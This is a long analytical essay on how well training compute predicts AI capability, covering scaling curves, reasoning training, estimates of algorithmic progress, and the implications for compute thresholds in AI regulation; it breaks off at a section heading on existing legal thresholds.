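Forecasters often predict a test score in two steps, as Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney describe in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). They use a scaling law to predict the loss, then fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy:

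accuracy = d + a / (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L)))

L is the loss, d is the score a model would get by guessing, and a is the most it can gain above that score. L₀ is the loss at which the model has made half of that gain, and b sets how steep the curve is.

Take a test with four options per question, so that guessing scores 25%. If b is 40 and L₀ is 0.85 (both invented for this example), the curve gives these scores:

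| Loss | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 25% |
| 0.91 | 31% |
| 0.85 | 63% |
| 0.80 | 91% |

The top two losses are roughly OpenAI's figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the company's latest models are below 0.8. In the example, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 adds 6 points to the score, while the slightly larger fall from 0.91 to 0.80 adds 60. A forecaster who had tested only the first two models couldn't have predicted the larger gain, because many different curves pass through two points on the flat part. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that forecasting is especially hard before models reach the steep part.

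A model can also gain a new skill with little change in its loss, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a skill, and learning it raises the probability the model gives the right token from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to 0.1, but the model's average loss falls by only about 0.002.

Gains look even more sudden on tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake 12% of the time. The success rate rises to 36% at 95% per step, and to 82% at 99%. Researchers disagree about how many of the sudden jumps come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues favour the explanation that complicated skills build on simpler ones, so a model makes little progress on a hard task until it has learned the simpler skills the task requires.

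Ability can also stop improving while loss keeps falling. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite cases of this in image and language models, and a few tests on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. So a developer who knows how much compute a run will use can predict its loss quite well and still be surprised by what the model can do.

### How much of the difference does compute explain?

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In Denain (2025), *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP score about as well as guessing. Above that level, scores rise by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest questions in MATH, a mathematics test, they rise by around 17 points per tenfold increase, but vary much more around the trend.

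There are large exceptions. In Epoch AI's table of results, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond after about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. A year later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a coding model that scored 43% with one sixteenth of the compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from other causes. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and fitted the formula

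ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures improvements shared by every developer, and the developer term measures what one company does better than the others. The coefficient of 0.79 means ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% across the 122 from major developers. In the full sample, nearly half of the variation remains unexplained even after also accounting for release period and developer. Models from the same company can differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match the score of one at the 90th.

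Mertens and colleagues also give a much higher figure for the frontier, where they say compute explains 80% to 90% of performance. This comes from breaking down the scores of only two models, the best at each end of their period. Llama 2 70B scored 30% and GPT-4.5 scored 85%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-4.5 used, so they rely on an outside estimate equivalent to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. If the true figure was 5 × 10²⁶, compute would still account for nearly 90% of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, using their coefficient. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that compute explains most of the improvement at the frontier seems fairly safe for models of that period.

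The effect of compute was also weaker among larger models. Among the major developers' models, the coefficient was 0.47 for the half trained with the most compute and 1.10 for the other half. Compute may help less at that scale. Another possible reason is that the largest models include those with the least certain compute figures, and errors in these figures make any real effect look smaller.

### Compute and time rise together

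Developers have used more compute almost every year while also finding better algorithms and data. On a chart of ability against compute, some of the gain that seems to come from compute is therefore due to other improvements.

The blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares models' training compute with their METR time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Across the models in the post, ten times the compute went with tasks about five times as long, and compute explained 73% of the variation in time horizon. But release date fitted the time horizons even better.

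The author still extended the line to superintelligence, and estimated that a "weak" superintelligence, able to complete a task that takes a person 100 years, would need about 10³⁵ FLOP. A "strong" one, able to complete a 5,000-year task, would need about 10³⁷. These estimates depend heavily on the line's slope. If the data include only the four GPT models, ten times the compute corresponds to tasks 3.2 times as long. Starting from the same point on the original line, that slope would multiply the compute needed for weak superintelligence by about 25.

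Comparing models that a developer released together in several sizes, using the same methods, can remove the effect of time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes this comparison for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, compute explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon, or 95% after an adjustment for how well each run had balanced model size against data. Ten times the compute corresponded to a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two thirds of the slope in the blog post, which suggests that roughly a third of the apparent effect of compute there came from other improvements over time.

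This is good evidence that compute itself raises ability, but it comes from 30 data points and two families. Whitfill and colleagues estimated many of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. A curve that flattens as compute grows also fits their data slightly better than a straight line.

Ho and colleagues used the same approach with a broader measure of ability, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index. Individual benchmarks are poor for long comparisons because models soon get nearly everything right. The index combines 38 of them by assuming that

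score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models. This lets researchers compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as their tests are connected through other models that took more than one test.

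Capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. In three generations of Llama models, ten times the compute added between 0.28 and 0.46 units. The best models overall improved by 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year with compute held constant. Plotting the best models' capability against their compute would therefore exaggerate the effect of compute about twofold. Their range for the contribution of better methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the exaggeration could be as small as a fifth or as large as tenfold.

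Whitfill and colleagues offer a reason not to discount compute this much. Finding better algorithms also takes compute, so compute may be responsible for some of the progress that seems to come with time. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they expect AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if past trends continued. But their model assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on compute, not on the number of human or AI researchers. This rules out a software intelligence explosion, so we can't use the model to judge whether compute would remain a good indicator during one.

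Ability also has no natural unit like the FLOP. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time a human needs rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point by comparing the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A straight line on either scale therefore doesn't mean that each tenfold increase in compute is equally useful.

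A single score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies between skills. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the index in September 2026, at 166, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. The published index uses larger numbers than the original scale, with GPT-5 set at 150. Still, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks in it, so the index is a reasonable summary of how models do on tests.

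### Training models to reason

Most of this evidence comes from models trained mainly to predict text. Since September 2024, developers have increasingly added reinforcement learning for reasoning. They give a pre-trained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training adjusts its parameters to make the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model gets better at breaking up problems, noticing mistakes and trying another approach.

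Reasoning training can take little compute because the model has already picked up most of the facts and methods it needs in pre-training, and reasoning training makes it better at using them. Training after pre-training also started from a small base. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts pre-training at about 100 times the compute of all later training for most models until then. At that ratio, tripling the later training would raise the total from 101 units to 103, or 2%, while tripling pre-training would raise it to 301. Epoch thinks that, with the new methods, tripling later training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training.

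An early example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably built from GPT-4o. An article by Epoch AI and contributors from Google DeepMind compares the two models. When o1 reasoned at length, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest MATH questions. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. At 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, gaining those 29 points on GPQA Diamond through compute alone would have taken about 260 times as much.

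DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner comparison because the same model was tested before and after reasoning training. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps, which used only a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

### Letting a model think for longer

Developers and users can also improve results by using more compute each time they run a model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential from parallel methods. In a sequential method, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning, and each step can build on or correct the ones before it. In a parallel method, the model makes several separate attempts, and a checking program or a majority vote picks the answer.

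If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 50. The extra attempts only help if something can recognise the right answer. A majority vote among the answers fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

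The extra compute is tiny compared with training. For Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or one hundred-millionth of what Microsoft used to pre-train the model. The user gets much better answers, but the model's training compute stays the same. For someone who runs millions of such problems, the extra compute adds up.

Game programs showed this pattern earlier. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played Go well without search, but played much better when it could examine possible moves before choosing one. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also note that reasoning step by step can produce new abilities on tasks where larger models had stopped improving. A forecaster who measured only immediate answers would have wrongly concluded that these tasks were beyond current models.

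### The case of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP in pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year.

GPT-4.5 was a very large model. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on its development, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute to train it, so the company had to combine several. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was smaller but clearly better. On the original scale of the Epoch index, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. Judging by the Llama families, a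 gain that large would normally take 16 to 110 times as much training compute.

Epoch AI explains the result with a rough calculation. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on later training. With reasoning methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training could perform about as well overall. The total cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving in pre-training is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

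Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. Reasoning training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and many good problems, which take time to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much reasoning training as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch isn't sure how much that affected the decision.

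*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. It finds that GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicts, or better. tmychow therefore disagrees with people who took GPT-4.5 as proof that larger training runs had stopped working. On this view, OpenAI got roughly the improvement it paid for with GPT-4.5, then found a cheaper way to get a bigger one.

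Mertens and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4.5 made relatively poor use of its compute. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different compute estimates. The blog assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one twentieth of the figure Mertens and colleagues use. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which also suggests that Mertens and colleagues' figure is too high.

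Other models besides GPT-5 also achieved top results without the largest training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. One of them was OpenAI's o3, which Ho and colleagues estimate has the same score as Grok 4, 2.51. If these estimates are right, Grok 4 used about eight times as much training compute as o3 to reach that score.

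GPT-5 probably took more compute in total to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, with much of it going to experiments. Someone who counted only final training runs would have missed this increase.

### What the training total leaves out

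In their article, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind contributors give three reasons why training compute has become a worse guide to ability. Two of them are that some FLOP improve a model more than others, as reasoning training shows, and that the usual total leaves out some of the compute developers use.

In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the predictions of a large "teacher". An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The student's total normally excludes the compute used to train the teacher, although the student couldn't have become so good without it. Developers also use models to write training data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Developers may also train separate reward models to judge answers during reinforcement learning.

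The article's last reason is that ability depends on the tools a model can use. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files and other programs, which makes it much better at programming without further training.

FLOP counts can understate reasoning training even when developers include it. During reasoning training, chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory while the model writes out its attempts. A commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* estimates that, in one plausible setup, chips run at about 12% of their peak speed during this stage, compared with 40% in pre-training. At those rates, the same number of chips running for the same time would perform less than a third as many FLOP in reasoning training as in pre-training.

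In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Reasoning training couldn't keep growing that fast. At tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, it would have gone from 1% of GPT-4's compute in September 2024 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by September 2026. This is about a year's work for all of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, if each one sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can also move existing chips from other work to reasoning training, but the number of those chips is limited.

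Part of the 2025 forecast seems to have come true, since Genewein and colleagues found that later training was catching up with pre-training in compute. Once the two are equal, tripling reasoning training doubles total training compute, whereas it used to add only 2%. Further gains from reasoning training should therefore show up in the FLOP count again. Epoch AI expected this in 2025, when it predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. There seems to be no public estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute to test that prediction.

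Training totals will still not count the compute used for longer reasoning at run time. The amount of such reasoning that is possible also depends on more than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Sorting strong models from weak ones

The best argument for using compute as an indicator is that these exceptions are small compared with the full range of compute. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. A commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* argues that studies of leading models alone make compute look less useful than it is, because those models all use similar amounts. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball, but it may not predict who plays best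 among professionals who are all tall.

The variation that Mertens and colleagues found between models from the same developer gives a rough idea of how reliably compute indicates ability. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.63 orders of magnitude. The table uses this standard deviation to compare two models that a developer released in the same period.

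| How much more compute one model used | Chance that it scores higher |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 63% |
| 10 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 99% |

The chances are lower for models from different developers or periods. They are probably also lower for current models, because Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models. When they added ten, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the most important factor.

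Epoch AI and its co-authors accept that compute can't predict exactly what a model will do, but they expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in models from the developers that spend the most on it. That is a good reason to examine the largest models first, but a much weaker reason to trust an estimate that superintelligence needs a particular number of FLOP. Even when one existing model was trained with ten times as much compute as another, there is some doubt about which is better, and the estimates for superintelligence are many orders of magnitude above the compute used for any model that researchers have tested.

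## How fast does the compute needed for a given ability fall?

Better algorithms and better training data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. Cotra underestimated how fast this happens, which is the main reason her forecast dates were too late. Published estimates of the annual fall in required compute range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Even at 3-fold, a compute threshold that marks a particular ability today will be 27 times too high in three years.

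### Fix the performance, count the compute

The usual way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute that reaches it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the AlexNet study that Cotra relied on, found that the compute needed fell 44-fold over seven years. At the pace of the original Moore's law, hardware would have become only 11 times more efficient in that time.

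How fast the compute requirement falls depends on the level of ability chosen as the target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. If the target is easy, an old method can reach it with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. If the target is hard, the old method might need an enormous amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

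Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided picking a single target. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each one predicted standard samples of text. They then fitted the Hoffmann scaling law with one change, which lets each parameter and each token count for more in later years:

effective N = N × e^(at)  and  effective D = D × e^(bt)

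Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates of improvement. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The best estimate of this halving time was 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. Most people round this to threefold. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly falls of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

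The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at a given time, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate substantially in either direction.

Other sources give similar numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, compares the 2024 estimate with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold estimate from a study of AI prices. The price study measured the cost of running models rather than training them, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

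### Catching up and getting there first

Catch-up progress means reaching an existing level of ability with less compute. In early 2025, for example, DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months, with less training compute. Anyone who knows the two compute figures can measure this kind of progress directly. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, at a given amount of compute. Measuring it requires comparing those models with one that nobody built, such as a 2020 design trained with the compute of 2025.

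Ho and colleagues estimated the missing comparison in their 2025 work on benchmarks. They assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. Their comparisons within Llama families give an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take

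e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much compute. The sixfold figure is very uncertain because k is. The Llama 2 models alone give 4-fold a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20-fold, and the full range is from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. Ho and his co-authors are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress and come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher used a set of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that had reached it, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across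 the scores was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The individual results vary enormously. The compute needed fell about twofold a year for a score of 50 and 30,000-fold a year for a score of 45. The estimate for 45 is based on six models released within seven months. This kind of method can turn a small accident of timing into a huge annual rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and perhaps a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold reduction every month, or about 240-million-fold a year.

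In the comments on Scher's post, a critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher left both out, the median was still 16 and the average was 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes newer models look better than they are. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, and the extra compute this takes each time someone uses them offsets part of the saving in training compute. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the following year. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

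Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from what each study counts. The 2024 study covers an earlier period and measures only how well models predict text, so it leaves out all the gains from later training, including reasoning. Scher's figures include some of those gains, as well as the compute saved by distillation, while Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their 2025 data. In the *Least understood driver* post, Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 and the 2025 study, guesses that the true rate for all training is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but says his guess could easily change.

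The frontier rate matters most for judging how near superintelligence is, because there is no superintelligent system yet for others to catch up with. The catch-up rate shows how quickly others could build one with less compute once somebody had built the first.

### Better data, and inventions that need scale

Some of these rates seem too high to come from better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two designs aren't very different. In its post, Epoch AI gives two explanations but finds neither fully convincing.

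One explanation is that most of the improvement comes from data. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages, and now use carefully processed text, much of it generated by other models to teach specific skills. Companies spend billions of dollars on this.

The other explanation is that a few inventions save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without various improvements. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as one built on the LSTM, the standard design before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

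By contrast, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the LSTM that grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as Gundlach and his co-authors moved from an easy target to a harder one that needed more compute. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that all the improvements since 2012 together cut the compute needed about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better split between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found account for 88% of this reduction. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total reduction might be only 20-fold.

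Genewein and colleagues take the usual view that algorithmic progress comes mostly from many small improvements that add up. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a few large inventions matter more, and part of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas is developers using old ideas at larger scale. The measured rate of progress then depends on which architecture is the baseline. Modern transformers appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs simply because training runs keep getting bigger, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

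The study's main weakness is its small scale. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures depend on extrapolating the trend across several orders of magnitude of compute. It also doesn't test better data or reasoning training. Models have kept improving over the past year or so without much growth in training compute, and improvements in data explain this better than scale does.

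### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose some ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

10²⁶ / g^t FLOP

The table converts this into numbers of chips. It assumes a 90-day training run on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 30% of that speed. Today's run would need about 43,000 H100s.

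| Fall per year | Compute needed after three years | H100s needed after three years | Time until eight H100s are enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,600 | 7.8 years |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 200 | 4.8 years |
| 16-fold | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 10 | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Less than one | 2.1 years |

A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would miss the ability in every row. But the training run in the first row still needs a large cluster that costs tens of millions of dollars, while a hobbyist could do the run in the last row.

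Better hardware further reduces the cost of reaching a given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this cuts the cost about 60-fold in three years.

### Will these rates last?

The last row of the table is hard to believe because it requires a 216,000-fold saving in three years, and nobody has observed anything like that. Extending the trend in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study suggests a total saving of 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain even half that large. They also say they have no compelling evidence that modern methods can make extremely small models perform as well as much larger ones. Scher's rates come from comparisons over months or a couple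 of years, and they may not compound over longer periods.

Some of the savings are also one-off, such as those from switching to reasoning models. If most progress comes from rare inventions like the transformer, it will probably arrive in jumps, with slower years in between.

Distillation may not carry over to new abilities, because a small model can only learn from a larger one that already exists. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to match last year's best performance without helping anyone exceed it. Similarly, developers can prepare data for the benchmarks they want to do well on, but nobody has a test for superintelligence. The compute needed therefore probably falls more slowly for abilities that no model has yet than for known ones.

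Progress may also be faster than these estimates suggest, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for reasoning training for any of the estimates to fully capture improvements in it. Past rates may also be a poor guide if AI takes over the research. For the frontier over the next three years, a 3-fold to 10-fold fall in required compute each year seems a reasonable working range, although the evidence doesn't rule out values well outside it.

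### How much compute does the research take?

Researchers have to train models to test new algorithms, so a limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-wrote the Direct Approach) investigated how large this effect would be. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training. For each one, he estimated the compute used for the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware.

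Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the researchers trained each model on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP because they are faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

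Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed if no project could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s. He found that they could have developed about half. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American restrictions on chip exports probably won't slow it in rival countries either.

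These figures cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts and later checking that an idea still helps in large models, which often takes much more compute. One of the people who trained GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully.

Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, a typical one will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and compute limits set at those levels might have more effect.

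Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially. The two studies are more compatible than this suggests, because inventing a method takes much less compute than getting its full benefit. The transformer could easily have been developed within either of Barnett's limits. But with only small training runs, its inventors would have seen a modest improvement and might not have realised how important it was. A strict limit would therefore probably still allow plenty of new ideas, but it would make it harder to tell which ones matter and would prevent the largest gains. Barnett's count of innovations can't show this because it gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment.

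### When dangerous training fits on a small cluster

In a later paper, *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett develops the consequences for governments. He imagines that major governments agree to prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. The agreement would work only if dangerous models need large clusters and every model below the threshold is safe.

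Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions. Once the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls below the threshold, governments have to lower the threshold. As the requirement keeps falling, small, unmonitored clusters become big enough to train one. Governments can monitor smaller clusters, but there are many more of these and the inspections become more intrusive. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough. Developers might also get around a limit on cluster size by spreading one training run across many permitted clusters.

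He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a published method. He therefore thinks that if governments wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months, they would also have to restrict some AI research. This would be easier while the number of people who can advance the frontier is small, and much harder once AI systems can do the research.

There is a convincing argument that a fixed limit would eventually fail if progress continued, but the timing is much less clear. According to the table, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit on eight H100s in two to eight years. If the dangerous ability takes 10³⁰ FLOP today and the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the wait is about 16 years instead of 8. Progress could also level off before then, since nobody knows the least compute that any given ability requires. Barnett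 says there is no clear point of no return and recommends acting early for that reason.

### Would lowering the threshold each year help?

The obvious fix is to adjust the threshold as algorithms improve. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU's AI Act allows updates to its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't include a formula for making them. Ansari also cites a proposal to review the threshold regularly and raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP.

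Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold that picks out the most advanced models of the day has to rise as training runs grow, or it will soon include ordinary ones. To warn of superintelligence, a threshold would have to mark a fixed ability, so it would have to fall as algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for that ability.

A falling threshold is only as good as the rate behind it. If a regulator divides the threshold by 3 each year while the true requirement falls 10-fold, then after three years it is too high by a factor of

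(10 / 3)³ ≈ 37

If the regulator assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, but it actually falls threefold, the threshold will be 37 times too low after three years. Both rates are well within the published ranges. Over the same period, a fixed threshold would end up 1,000 times too high if the true rate were tenfold and 27 times too high if it were threefold, so lowering the threshold threefold a year would help in either case.

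Regulators could measure the rate instead of assuming one. Each year they would find the least compute anyone had used to match some reference model, and lower the threshold in proportion. This would work reasonably well for abilities that several developers already have. But the measurement always comes late, and it misses efficient methods that a company keeps secret. The measured rate would also tend to be the catch-up rate, which probably exaggerates how fast the requirement falls for an ability nobody has reached.

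Indexing also can't correct a bad initial estimate. A threshold for superintelligence has to start from an estimate of how much compute superintelligence would need today, and those estimates are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. In the example, using the wrong rate for three years adds an error of a factor of 37, which is small by comparison.

As the threshold falls, it covers more harmless models. A threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls threefold a year would be about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below the 7 × 10²⁴ that Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Base-1. Covering more harmless models might be tolerable if the threshold is used as a filter to choose which models to examine, but not if it is used as an alarm.

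## What compute thresholds have been set, and what do they track?

The European Union, California and New York have laws that apply to AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, depending on the law. Lawmakers chose these figures to single out the most advanced models at the time, and neither comes from an estimate of how much compute superintelligence would need. Proposals to prevent superintelligence use similar or lower figures.

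### The thresholds in law

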